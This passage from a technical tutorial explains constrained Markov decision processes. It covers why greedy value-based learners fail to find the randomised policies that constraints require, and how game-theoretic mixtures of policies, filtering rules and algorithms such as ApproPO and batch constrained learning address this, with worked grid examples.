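Szepesvári explains the extra condition on the policy with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the loser of each round pays the winner one coin. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even with any strategy, including rock every time. But if Alice always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. Bob has nothing to gain by switching only if Alice also plays each move a third of the time.

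In a CMDP, the agent is in Alice's position and the adversary who sets $\lambda$ is in Bob's. On the grid the adversary tries to raise the combined cost, which for a policy with probability $w$ is

$$12 - 2w + \lambda(w - 0.5)$$

If the agent always takes the short route, the cost is $10 + 0.5\lambda$, which the adversary can raise without limit. If the agent always takes the safe route, the cost is $12 - 0.5\lambda$, which the adversary can raise to 12 by setting $\lambda$ to 0. If the agent takes each route half the time ($w = 0.5$), the $\lambda$ terms cancel and the cost is 11 whatever the adversary does. All three policies cost 11 when $\lambda = 2$, but only the last is still optimal when the adversary can change $\lambda$.

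Ding and colleagues define the solution of a CMDP in the same way, as a saddle point: a policy and a multiplier such that neither side gains by changing alone. Q-learning at a fixed $\lambda^*$ checks only the agent's side. This is why they regard it as a mistake to treat the CMDP as an ordinary MDP even with the best multiplier in hand. (Adjusting the multiplier over many rounds brings the adversary back in, but each round still ends in a greedy policy.)

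Choosing a different reward would not remove the problem, because any reward that depends only on the state and action has a deterministic optimal policy. Such a reward therefore cannot make a randomised policy the only optimal one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states that a fixed reward of this kind cannot express a wider class of goals that includes CMDPs. The paper recasts these goals as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the costs.

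### How small errors decide the tie

A learning agent rarely has exact values, so its estimates almost never tie exactly. Suppose that at $\lambda = 2$ it estimates the cost of the short route as 12.03 and of the safe route as 11.98, so it takes the safe route in every episode. If the first estimate were lower by 0.06, it would take the short route in every episode. An error too small to matter in an ordinary problem therefore moves the average risk from one extreme to the other.

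More training doesn't solve this. Even if the errors shrink a thousandfold, one action still has a slightly better estimate, and the greedy rule picks it every time. A small error in the multiplier has the same effect. At $\lambda = 1.999$, for example, the short route is better by 0.001. If the estimates keep shifting during training, the agent may alternate between the routes, but how often it takes each one depends on the noise and the learning rate, so there is no reason for the resulting mix to match the limit.

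Planning algorithms have the same difficulty even when they know the transition probabilities. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025) point out in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* that a standard planner stops once its values are accurate to within a tolerance in the states that one greedy policy visits. This is enough for an ordinary problem, where any optimal policy will do. But the values in states that only other optimal policies visit may still be badly wrong, so the planner may not recognise that those policies are equally good.

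Their planner, CARL, first searches for $\lambda^*$. It then improves the values until they are accurate along every greedy policy, and treats actions within the tolerance of the best as tied. Finally, it finds how often to take each tied action by solving a separate system of linear equations and inequalities, in which any cost with a positive multiplier must equal its limit. On the grid, that condition is $w \times 1 = 0.5$, so the probability $w$ is 0.5.

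CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier planners. Scalarisation can therefore be an efficient part of an exact method. The values narrow the choice to a few actions, and the limits and a separate count of each cost then determine the probability of each action. However, this last step uses the transition probabilities, which a Q-learning agent does not have.

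### The best action depends on the start

In Szepesvári's two-state example, the right probabilities also depend on $\beta$, the chance of starting on the left, and he gives a formula for them. Only the first step counts. From the left, staying earns nothing, while moving right earns 1 in the first reward and $-1$ in the second. Starting on the right earns 1 in both. The expected total of the second reward must be at least 0.

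Let $p$ be the probability of staying when on the left. The constraint is

$$-\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta) \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}$$

Staying earns nothing, so the agent should stay no more often than the constraint requires. When $\beta$ is at least one half, the best policy is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}$$

The second reward has a lower limit, so scalarisation adds $\lambda$ times that reward. Moving right is then worth $1 - \lambda$ and staying is worth 0. For every $\beta$ strictly between 0.5 and 1, the best multiplier is $\lambda = 1$, so both actions are worth 0.

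| Chance of starting left, $\beta$ | Value of staying and of moving at $\lambda^*$ | Best chance of staying, $p^*$ | Reward of best policy | Reward of best feasible deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 and 0 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The learned values are the same in every row, while the correct probability ranges from a third to nearly nine tenths. At $\beta = 0.75$, a greedy agent that breaks the tie by staying earns 0.25, half as much as the best policy. If it breaks the tie by moving, it earns 1, but its second total is $-0.5$, which violates the constraint. Tossing a fair coin also violates the constraint, with a second total of $-0.125$.

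The best policy depends on the starting distribution even when the agent takes the future into account. Ding and colleagues work through the same example with a discount factor of 0.25. If the agent starts on the left with probability 7/9, the unique best policy stays half the time.

An ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state, which lets the Bellman equation work state by state. Adding two entrances to the example shows how this fails under a constraint. Entrance A leads to the left state with probability 0.75 and entrance B with probability 0.6; otherwise both lead to the right state. The entrances give no reward, and the episode ends after one action on the left or right. Discounting now scales both totals equally, so it doesn't affect the constraint.

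An agent that starts at entrance A should stay on the left two thirds of the time, and one that starts at entrance B should stay one third of the time. If the episode starts in the left state, the agent should always stay, because it has no chance of a right start to offset the $-1$. These are three different probabilities for the same state, and a stationary policy can use only one of them.

A policy that is best from each starting state separately may not be best when the starting state is random. In the original two-state example, always staying is optimal if the agent always starts on the left, and as good as any other policy if it always starts on the right. Yet at $\beta = 0.75$ it earns only half the optimum. An agent that solved the constrained problem separately for each starting state would never find the better policy.

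With $\lambda$ fixed, the Bellman equation holds again because cost has the same weight everywhere. But at the best $\lambda$, the two actions on the left have equal value, so the equation does not determine how often to take each.

### Discarding actions that cost too much

Another approach avoids Lagrange multipliers. The agent learns one set of values for reward and another for expected future cost. In each state, it discards the actions whose learned cost exceeds the limit and takes the remaining action with the highest reward value. If every action exceeds the limit, it takes the one with the lowest learned cost.

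This rule still produces a deterministic policy. In the two-state example, it discards moving right and earns 0.25 at $\beta = 0.75$. On the grid with a limit of 0.9, it discards the short route, which has one risky step, and takes 12 steps when 10.2 is possible. It applies the limit in every state, whereas a CMDP applies it only to the average over starting states.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study systems such as self-driving cars. For these systems they want a deterministic policy, because it is easier to explain, and a bound on the probability of failure in every state. They show that the filtering rule can fail even when these are the requirements.

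Their example has a failure exit, two ordinary states and a goal, arranged in a row. An episode ends at either the exit or the goal, and each step earns $-1$, so shorter episodes have higher returns. In the state beside the exit, the agent can choose to move towards the exit or away from it. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. In the other state, the agent has no choice. It reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to the state beside the exit with probability 0.7.

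Heading for the exit is the quicker way to finish and has the higher reward value whatever the agent does later. The probability of failure may be at most 0.85. The estimated probability for each action depends on what the agent will do on later visits to the same state:

| Policy on later visits | Failure probability if it now heads towards the exit | Failure probability if it now heads away |
|---|---|---|
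| Always away | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Always towards | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Suppose the agent's policy is always to head away. Heading towards the exit once would then carry a risk of 0.82, which is within the limit, and has the higher reward value, so the agent switches. The new policy heads towards the exit on every visit, which raises the risk to 0.89 and exceeds the limit, so the agent switches back. The risk estimate returns to 0.82, and the cycle repeats forever.

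These figures are exact, so better estimates would not stop the switching. The learned cost of an action measures the risk of taking it once and then following the current policy, but an agent that adopts the action takes it every time it visits the state. The switching occurs for any limit between 0.82 and 0.89. If training stops at the wrong point in the cycle, the agent keeps a policy that violates the limit.

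A stochastic policy could lie between the two. If the agent heads towards the exit with a probability of about 0.82 on each visit, its failure probability is exactly 0.85, and on average it finishes sooner than an agent that always heads away. Filtering cannot find this policy because it only compares single actions.

Lee and colleagues keep the policy deterministic and stop the cycle by making rejections permanent. Once heading towards the exit has failed the test with an estimated risk of 0.89, the agent cannot choose it again, even when the estimate falls to 0.82. On its own, this fix is fragile because estimates early in learning are often nearly random and could permanently rule out a safe action.

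The algorithm therefore rejects actions over a growing time horizon. It first calculates each action's probability of causing failure within one step, which does not depend on later choices. It discards actions whose probability is above the limit, finds the best policy using the rest, and uses that policy to estimate each remaining action's probability of causing failure within two steps. It repeats this up to a chosen horizon, and an action must pass at every stage to remain available. In the example, the estimate for heading towards the exit is 0.70 at one step, 0.847 at three and 0.878 at five, so the algorithm discards that action at the fifth stage and chooses a policy of always heading away.

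The set of available actions can only shrink, so with finitely many actions it eventually stops changing. After that, the algorithm is solving an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. However, the algorithm is cautious, because its risk estimates tend to be too high and it never restores an action that fails at one horizon. The estimates tend to be too high because each one assumes an earlier policy that faced fewer restrictions.

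Lee and colleagues compared the two rules on a grid beside a cliff, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.5 and in a random direction otherwise. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, simple filtering kept switching policies and wrongly classed its current policy as safe. Their method had neither problem, but it requires known transition probabilities, and they left a version that learns without them to future work. They also warn that the instability is easy to miss in practice because it looks like ordinary noise under some training settings, especially with neural networks.

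## Mixing whole policies found by a value-based learner

At a fixed multiplier, Q-learning finds either the short route or the safe route on the grid, but the best policy under the risk limit takes each route in half of its episodes. Q-learning can find both routes if it runs at more than one multiplier. The agent then has to work out how often to use each.

One way to learn a randomised policy is to keep changing the multiplier, train and store a new greedy policy after each change, and combine the stored policies into a mixed policy. With a suitable rule for changing the multiplier, the mixture comes as close as we like to solving the constrained problem, even if every policy in it is deterministic.

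The procedure is a repeated game between a player who sets the multiplier and a player who chooses the policy. On the grid, the agent wants to take few steps, so let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total it tries to keep low, $G(\pi)$ the expected cost under the limit, and $d$ the limit. In each round, the policy player pays the multiplier player

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = C(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(G(\pi) - d\big)$$

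A round has three steps:

1. The multiplier player announces $\lambda_t$.
2. The policy player trains a policy $\pi_t$ that minimises $L(\pi,\lambda_t)$. This best response is the solution of an ordinary MDP, so Q-learning or DQN can find it.
3. The multiplier player looks at the cost $G(\pi_t)$ and raises the multiplier if the policy broke the limit, or lowers it if the policy stayed below:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(G(\pi_t) - d)\big)$$

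After $T$ rounds, the agent gives each of the $T$ policies the same weight. A policy that was the best response in 30% of the rounds therefore has a total weight of 30%.

### One hundred rounds on the grid

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.4. The limit is 0.5 risky steps, so each round with the short route raises $\lambda$ by $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and each round with the safe route lowers it by 0.2. The short route is the best response whenever $\lambda$ is below 2.

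| Round | $\lambda$ | Best response | Risky steps | $\lambda$ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | short | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | short | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | short | 1 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 2.1 | safe | 0 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.9 | short | 1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.9 | short | 1 | 2.1 |

The agent takes the short route in the first ten rounds and then alternates. After 100 rounds it has taken the short route $10 + 45 = 55$ times. The mixed policy therefore takes the short route in 55% of episodes and averages 10.9 steps and 0.55 risky steps, which is still 0.05 over the limit.

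The excess comes from the first ten rounds, when risk was too cheap. Every change in $\lambda$ is 0.4 times that round's excess, so the total excess over all rounds is the overall change in $\lambda$ divided by 0.4. Here that is $(2.1 - 0.1)/0.4 = 5$ risky steps, or 0.05 per round. After 1,000 rounds the total is still 5, so the average excess is only 0.005. (If $\lambda$ ever hits zero, the same calculation gives an upper bound.)

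An engineer who needs to meet the limit sooner can use a stricter limit in the update. With 0.45 instead of 0.5, exactly 50 of the first 100 best responses are the short route.

The last policy alone never solves the problem. It takes the short route if training stops after round 100 and the safe route if training stops one round later. A smaller step size would keep $\lambda$ closer to 2 but would not remove the jump between routes.

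This alternation produces the right frequencies in the long run, unlike the switching that noisy value estimates can cause. If the agent takes the short route too often, the penalty for risk rises until it takes the safe route, so the limit on risk determines how often it takes each one.

### Why the average works

The proof depends on how well the multiplier player does. Its regret is the difference between what the best constant multiplier would have earned against the same policies and what the player actually earned:

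$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le B}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\pi_t,\lambda) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)$$

The cap $B$ is necessary because a larger constant multiplier always does better against policies that break the limit on average. A rule for choosing multipliers is "no-regret" if its average regret, $\text{Regret}_T/T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever policies the other player chooses.

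With $B = 4$, the multiplier player in the 100-round example earns 10.905 per round on average. A constant multiplier of 4 would have earned $10.9 + 4 \times 0.05 = 11.1$, so the average regret is 0.195.

Let $v$ be the lowest value of $C$ that any policy can achieve within the limit, which is 11 on the grid, and let $\delta$ be the average regret. The optimal constrained policy never costs more than $v$ in the game, because it respects the limit and $\lambda$ is not negative. A best response costs no more than that, so the average payment is at most $v$. No constant multiplier would have earned more than $\delta$ above the average payment. The totals of a mixed policy $\bar\pi$ are the averages of its members' totals, so

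$$C(\bar\pi) + \lambda\,\big(G(\bar\pi) - d\big) \le v + \delta \qquad \text{for every } \lambda \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } B$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ shows that the mixed policy is at most $\delta$ worse than the optimum. Setting $\lambda = B$ limits the constraint violation, because a large violation multiplied by $B$ would break the inequality. More precisely, at the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ no policy has a combined total below $v$. Subtracting that fact from the inequality at $\lambda = B$ gives

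$$G(\bar\pi) - d \le \frac{\delta}{B - \lambda^*}$$

provided that $B$ is larger than $\lambda^*$. On the grid this allows a violation of $0.195/2$, or about 0.1. The actual violation is half that.

Freund and Schapire developed this method of solving games in the 1990s. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of the general version. The proof also shows that the average multiplier approaches an optimal strategy for the player who chooses the multiplier.

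The proof doesn't require the individual policies to randomise, so greedy policies are sufficient. However, the agent must average the policies' outcomes by drawing one policy per episode. Averaging their Q-tables and acting greedily on the result would produce a single deterministic policy.

The simple update used on the grid is online gradient descent, for which Zinkevich proved a regret bound in 2003. If the multiplier's range has width $W$ and the excess in each round is at most $M$ in absolute value, a step size of $W/(M\sqrt{T})$ keeps the total regret over $T$ rounds to at most $WM\sqrt{T}$. With $W = 4$ and $M = 0.5$, the average regret is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000, so reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

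The step size in the bound shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. With a constant step of 0.4, the swings between 1.9 and 2.1 add 0.05 per round to the multiplier player's regret, so its average regret never falls to zero. The mixture on the grid still approaches an even split, but the general proof requires the smaller steps.

Small errors in the action values do much less harm here than with a single greedy policy. If a biased learner switches to the safe route at $\lambda = 1.6$ instead of 2, the multiplier settles around 1.6 and the agent still takes each route about half the time. Errors in measuring the cost are more serious. If the multiplier player uses an estimate of 0.9 risky steps for the short route when the true number is 1, the mixture settles at about 56% short routes, and more rounds won't correct it.

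### Learning from a fixed log

An agent can easily measure a policy's cost if it can try the policy out. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) built the game for an agent that cannot do this and has only a log of past steps. Each step in the log records a state, an action, the next state, and the costs incurred. The policies that produced the log may have broken the limits.

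To find the best response, Le and colleagues use fitted Q iteration. It starts with an arbitrary value function $Q_0$, and in iteration $k$ it calculates a target for every step in the log:

$$y = c + \lambda g + \gamma \min_b Q_{k-1}(s',b)$$

Here $c$ is the objective cost of the step and $g$ is its constraint cost. With several constraints, the target includes each constraint's cost multiplied by its own $\lambda_i$. This is the Q-learning target, with a minimum instead of a maximum because lower costs are better. The method computes it for the whole log at once, and a regression then fits a new function $Q_k$ to these targets. After the last iteration, the policy takes the action with the lowest value in each state.

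To measure the policy's costs, they introduce fitted Q evaluation. This works in the same way, except that the target uses the action that the policy $\pi$ would take next:

$$y = g + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s', \pi(s'))$$

The algorithm runs this once for the objective and once for each constraint. The log needs enough examples of the states that $\pi$ reaches and the actions it takes there, but it doesn't have to contain any episodes that followed $\pi$ from start to finish.

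The multiplier player uses exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each $\lambda_i$ by $e^{\eta z_i}$, where $z_i$ is the policy's excess over the $i$-th limit, then rescales the multipliers to add up to $B$. A dummy constraint, whose excess is always zero, lets the real multipliers add up to less than $B$. On the grid with $B = 4$, the risk multiplier and the dummy would both start at 2. If the agent took the short route and $\eta$ were 0.4, the risk multiplier would rise to about 2.2 and the dummy would fall to 1.8. (The algorithm as printed has a minus sign in the exponent, which would lower the multiplier on a violated constraint.) With $m$ constraints, the regret of this rule grows with $\sqrt{T \log m}$, compared with $\sqrt{Tm}$ for online gradient descent.

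The algorithm stops when its upper and lower estimates of the optimum are within a chosen tolerance $\omega$ of each other. The upper estimate is the mixture's objective cost plus $B$ times its largest constraint violation, if it has one. For the lower estimate, the algorithm trains one more best response, this time to the average multiplier, and calculates that policy's combined cost.

In the 100-round example, the average multiplier is 1.9. The best response to it is the short route, which gives a lower estimate of $10 + 1.9 \times 0.5 = 10.95$. The upper estimate is 11.1 when $B = 4$. The two estimates are 0.15 apart, and the true optimum of 11 lies between them.

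Le and colleagues prove that the gap falls to $\omega$ within

$$\frac{16\, B^2\, \bar G^2 \log(m+1)}{\omega^2}$$

rounds, where $\bar G$ is an upper bound on the constraint costs. For the numbers on the grid, with $\bar G = 1$ and a gap of 0.15, this is about 7,900 rounds. The gradient rule took 100, so the bound is a poor guide to how long training takes.

When the algorithm stops, the mixture $\hat\pi$ satisfies each constraint up to a slack and the error of the evaluation step:

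$$G_i(\hat\pi) \le d_i + \frac{2(\bar C + \omega)}{B} + \text{evaluation error}$$

where $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the objective cost. The slack comes from a lemma in the appendix. The main theorem replaces $\bar C$ with $\bar C + B\bar G$, which makes the slack larger than $2\bar G$. A policy's cost can never exceed its limit by that much, so the main theorem's version guarantees nothing.

Even the lemma requires a large $B$. If $\bar C$ is 12, a slack of 0.05 requires a $B$ of at least 480. Since the number of rounds grows with $B^2$, the bound on rounds would rise from 7,900 to more than 100 million. The bound is loose because it must hold for any value of the best multiplier $\lambda^*$. If an engineer knows that some policy stays well below the limit, $\lambda^*$ cannot be very large, and the bound $\delta/(B-\lambda^*)$ gives a much smaller violation for a moderate $B$.

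The evaluation error depends on how well the log covers the states that the new policies visit. Le and colleagues illustrate the problem with a combination lock, in which an agent moves along a chain of states. One action takes it a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. If the logging policy picked between them at random, only about one attempt in 500,000 would reach the twentieth state without a mistake, so no algorithm could learn what happens there from a log of ordinary size.

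With good coverage, the error shrinks as the log grows, but it includes a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is 1,000, so the regressions must be very accurate for the theorem's guarantee to be useful.

### FrozenLake and CarRacing

Le and colleagues first tested the algorithm on FrozenLake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes in the ice. The log contained 5,000 trajectories from a deliberately imperfect policy. The agent tries to reach a goal while keeping its probability of falling into a hole to at most 0.1, about three quarters of the rate in the log.

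The gap between the two estimates fell quickly and steadily. The mixed policy satisfied the safety constraint throughout, and its success at reaching the goal rose to match that of a DQN agent trained online without any constraint.

This confirms that the algorithm can learn from a log, but FrozenLake does not test whether mixing is useful. An agent that falls into a hole cannot reach the goal, so the objective and the constraint both favour avoiding holes. If a mixture does as well as the unconstrained optimum, every policy in it must do so too. At least one of those policies must have a cost no higher than the mixture's average, so it would solve the problem on its own.

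CarRacing is harder. The agent sees a racetrack as a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. It earns reward for each new section of track and receives a small penalty for each time step. Le and colleagues constrained how often the car brakes and how far it strays from the centre of the lane. They set each limit at 75% of the level measured for a double DQN agent trained without constraints. These constraints do conflict with the objective, since a fast driver cuts corners and brakes hard before turns.

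The log had about 94,000 transitions from roughly 1,500 trajectories. The mixed policy broke the braking limit during the first several rounds, then met both limits while its driving kept improving. Its final objective cost was comparable to the unconstrained agent's.

For comparison, they trained policies at fixed multipliers in a grid search over many settings. About 10% of the policies met both limits, but none of those trained with least-squares policy iteration, a value-based method with a linear value function, did. The results also changed sharply with small changes in the multipliers, as one would expect from the jump from one route to the other at $\lambda = 2$.

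The CarRacing results therefore support using the game to find good multipliers without a grid search. They are weaker evidence for randomisation, because some single policies also met both limits, and the individual policies in the mixture almost always did. Le and colleagues suggest deploying one of the policies in the mixture, but the mixture's guarantee does not cover a single policy.

The experiment also shows why a new evaluation method was needed. The usual alternative, importance sampling, weights each logged episode by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. A deterministic policy gives zero probability to every action except the one it would choose, so a single different action in the log reduces the weight of the rest of the episode to zero. In CarRacing, where episodes last up to 469 steps, importance sampling typically estimated the policy's value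 as 0. Methods that also use a learned model of the environment did badly too, because the model could not predict more than a few steps ahead. The new method, fitted Q evaluation, was significantly more accurate than all of these in CarRacing and about as accurate as the best of them in FrozenLake.

### Constraints that are not simple limits

ApproPO, an algorithm by Miryoosefi and colleagues, solves a more general problem. The user specifies a convex target set, and the algorithm looks for a mixed policy whose measurement vector lies inside it. The user can define this set by placing upper limits on steps and risk, or by requiring the agent to visit the cells of a grid almost equally often. A list of separate cost limits would express the second requirement less directly.

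ApproPO minimises the distance between the measurement vector and the target set. To turn this into a game, Miryoosefi and colleagues first assume that the set is a convex cone, which means that adding two of its vectors, or multiplying one by a non-negative number, gives another vector in the set. Each convex cone $K$ has a polar cone $K^\circ$, which contains the vectors that form an angle of at least 90 degrees with everything in $K$. The distance from a point $x$ to the cone is then

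$$\text{dist}(x, K) = \max_{\lambda \in K^\circ,\; \|\lambda\| \le 1} \lambda \cdot x$$

Suppose $x$ lists how far a policy exceeds two limits. The target cone contains all vectors with no positive entry, and its polar cone contains all vectors with no negative entry. For $x = (0.3, 0.4)$, the distance from $x$ to the target cone is 0.5, and the best $\lambda$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points from the target cone to $x$. So $\lambda$ gives the most weight to the constraint with the largest violation. Its length is at most 1, so the user need not choose a cap $B$.

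For other convex sets, ApproPO adds a constant coordinate to every vector, which turns the set into a slice of a cone. The distances to the set and to the cone then differ by a small factor. A larger constant brings this factor closer to 1 but slows convergence.

The policy player's task is again an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, this time with the reward $-\lambda \cdot z$, where $z$ is the measurement vector of a single step. If the problem has a solution, the mixture after $T$ rounds is within

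$$\left(\frac{M}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_1\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \epsilon_0 + 2\epsilon_1$$

of a target cone, where $M$ is the largest possible length of $z$, $\epsilon_0$ is how far the learner's policies fall short of the best response, and $\epsilon_1$ is the error in measuring them. More rounds shrink only the first term. With $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that term starts at about 100 and needs a million rounds to fall to 0.1.

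A million training runs would be impractical, but ApproPO has two ways to save work. If the goal is only to reach the target set, the learner can use any policy with a reward of at least zero in each round instead of finding the best one. If even the best policy has a negative reward, the problem has no solution.

ApproPO also keeps a cache of earlier policies and their measurement vectors. When $\lambda$ changes, it calculates each cached policy's new reward by multiplying the policy's vector by $\lambda$, without running the policy again. If a cached policy's reward is high enough, ApproPO reuses that policy. Otherwise it starts training from the best one.

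On the grid with limits of 11 steps and 0.5 risky steps, the safe route differs from the limits by $(1, -0.5)$ and the short route by $(-1, 0.5)$. These vectors are opposites, so at least one of the routes has a reward of zero or more under any constraint weights. Once both routes are in the cache, ApproPO can run for any number of rounds without further training.

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small version of Mars rover, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without hitting rocks. In 5% of steps, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2, and the reward at least $-0.17$. A second version added a diversity constraint, which required the agent to spread its visits almost evenly over the upper-right half of the grid.

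Over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO satisfied the safety constraint on average after about 8,000 steps. They reached a similar reward in a similar number of steps to RCPO, an earlier actor-critic method that adjusts multipliers during training. The comparison is a little generous to ApproPO, since the researchers set its reward target just below the reward RCPO had achieved. ApproPO also produced the more even pattern of visits, which RCPO cannot enforce.

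These experiments don't show that the method works with a value-based learner. ApproPO trained its policies with A2C, an actor-critic method, so each policy in the mixture could already randomise at every step. The theory applies equally to greedy policies, but the experiments didn't test how well they would do in practice.

ApproPO did less well in a later comparison by several of the same researchers. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) introduced ConRL, which learns a model of the environment and gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken. Averaged over 10 runs, ConRL solved the constrained problem with far fewer trajectories than ApproPO or RCPO on Mars rover and a box-pushing task.

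One version of ConRL plans with value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to the learned model, and another plans with A2C. Both outperformed the earlier methods, so a value-based planner can work well inside a constrained learner. But most of the improvement probably came from better exploration, since neither ApproPO nor RCPO is designed to explore efficiently.

### Recent work with mixtures

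Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation*, use DQN as the policy player in the game and online gradient descent as the multiplier player. Their agent decides which storage containers, or totes, in a simulated warehouse should go to human or robotic workstations for repacking. The goal is to empty as many totes per hour as possible under four constraints, including the capacity of each kind of workstation.

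Two of the multipliers stayed near zero because the policies rarely broke the corresponding limits. The other two kept oscillating as successive policies moved above and below their limits. The mixture gradually approached the limits but lost some speed. In all 20 repetitions, the game also produced individual policies that satisfied all four constraints, although the theory does not guarantee this.

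Sengupta and colleagues report the results for one such policy:

| Policy | Totes emptied per hour | Unused human capacity | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy from the game | 20.5 | 83 | yes |
| Random actions | 9.2 | −33 | no |
| DQN without constraints | 61.8 | −563 | no |

The single policy leaves some of every allowance unused, and a mixture could use more. If the agent followed the unconstrained policy in 12.8% of episodes and the single policy in the rest, it would still meet every limit on average and would empty about 25.8 totes per hour, a quarter more than with the single policy alone. But the human stations would be badly overloaded in those 12.8% of episodes, so a warehouse manager might prefer the single policy. Sengupta and colleagues did not compare their method with a policy-gradient method for constrained problems.

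Many researchers deploy the last policy instead of the mixture, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Storing the mixture takes a lot of memory, and an individual policy drawn from it may break the limits by a wide margin. But the usual guarantees do not cover the last policy, which can oscillate even if it is stochastic.

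Lu and colleagues make the last policy converge by adding a penalty on the square of the constraint violation. On the grid with $\lambda = 2$ and a penalty weight of 4, either route alone has a combined cost of 11.5 and an even split has one of 11, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the correct mixture. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead adds an entropy term, which rewards the policy for randomising.

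A greedy learner cannot benefit from the squared penalty in the same way, because it can only choose between the two routes that cost 11.5. The penalty also depends on the policy's average cost over all episodes, so no fixed per-step reward can represent it, and the best response is no longer the solution of an ordinary MDP. Lu and colleagues therefore train policies with adjustable probabilities.

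Researchers continue to develop algorithms that return mixtures. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses one that averages several policies in each episode. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) give one that maximises the probability of reaching a target region while reaching another with at least a required probability. Their algorithm returns a mixture of deterministic policies, using Wei, Li and Yang's (2025) algorithm for average rewards, and needs a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

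Wagner and colleagues also describe an undiscounted problem that a mixed policy can solve but a stationary stochastic policy cannot. At each step, an agent can stay where it is or leave, and if it leaves, it is equally likely to end up at a target or in a trap. It must avoid the trap forever with a probability of at least 0.9, so it can leave in at most 20% of episodes, which gives it a 10% chance of reaching the target. A stationary policy with any chance of leaving at each step will eventually leave, so it falls into the trap half the time. The optimal mixed policy makes a single draw at the start of each episode, after which it always stays, with probability 0.8, or leaves at once, with probability 0.2.

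Mixtures can be suboptimal when the agent must visit two places repeatedly. If each deterministic policy returns to only one of the places, drawing a policy at the start of an episode commits the agent to that place throughout, whereas an agent that alternates would visit both. Wagner and colleagues show that adding one bit of memory to record the place visited last makes mixtures of two deterministic policies optimal again.

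## Storing fewer policies in the mixture

An agent with a mixed policy needs memory for every policy in the mixture. This hardly matters for small tables of action values. On the grid, 100 rounds of the game between policy and multiplier produce only two different routes, so the agent can store each route once, with its weight. But a neural network trained from scratch in each round ends up with different parameters every time, even when it produces the same route as an earlier network, so after 100 rounds the agent has 100 networks to store.

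The number of networks also grows with the accuracy required. Miryoosefi and colleagues prove a bound for ApproPO in which halving the distance to the target set takes four times as many rounds, and up to four times as many networks.

Some methods can rebuild their policies instead of storing them. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) describes an algorithm that returns a mixture but stores only the regression weights it needs to reconstruct each past policy. With deep networks, rebuilding a policy would usually require retraining it.

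Cai and colleagues designed their method to keep the mixture small from the start. It relies on the fact that a constraint on expected totals depends only on a policy's measurement vector, which has far fewer entries than a network has parameters.

### Minimising a distance

Let $J(\pi)$ be the measurement vector of policy $\pi$, with $m$ entries, and let $\Omega$ be the convex set of vectors that satisfy the constraints. On the grid, $m$ is 2 and $\Omega$ is the rectangle of up to 11 steps and up to 0.5 risky steps. Cai and colleagues look for a mixture whose measurement vector $x$ minimises

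$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{dist}(x,\Omega)^2$$

If some mixture satisfies the constraints, the minimum is zero.

The possible values of $x$ form the convex hull of all the policies' measurement vectors. The agent has no list of these vectors and can find a new one only by training a policy. The conditional gradient method, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956, suits this situation because it only needs a way to minimise a linear function over the hull. Each round $t$ has three steps:

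1. Find the point $\omega$ in $\Omega$ closest to the current $x$. The gradient of $f$ is then $\lambda = x - \omega$.
2. Train a policy $\pi$ that minimises $\lambda \cdot J(\pi)$. As in ApproPO, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning task, in which a step with measurement vector $c$ earns $-\lambda \cdot c$.
3. Measure $J(\pi)$ and move $x$ part of the way towards it: $x_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\, J(\pi)$, with $\eta = 2/(t+1)$.

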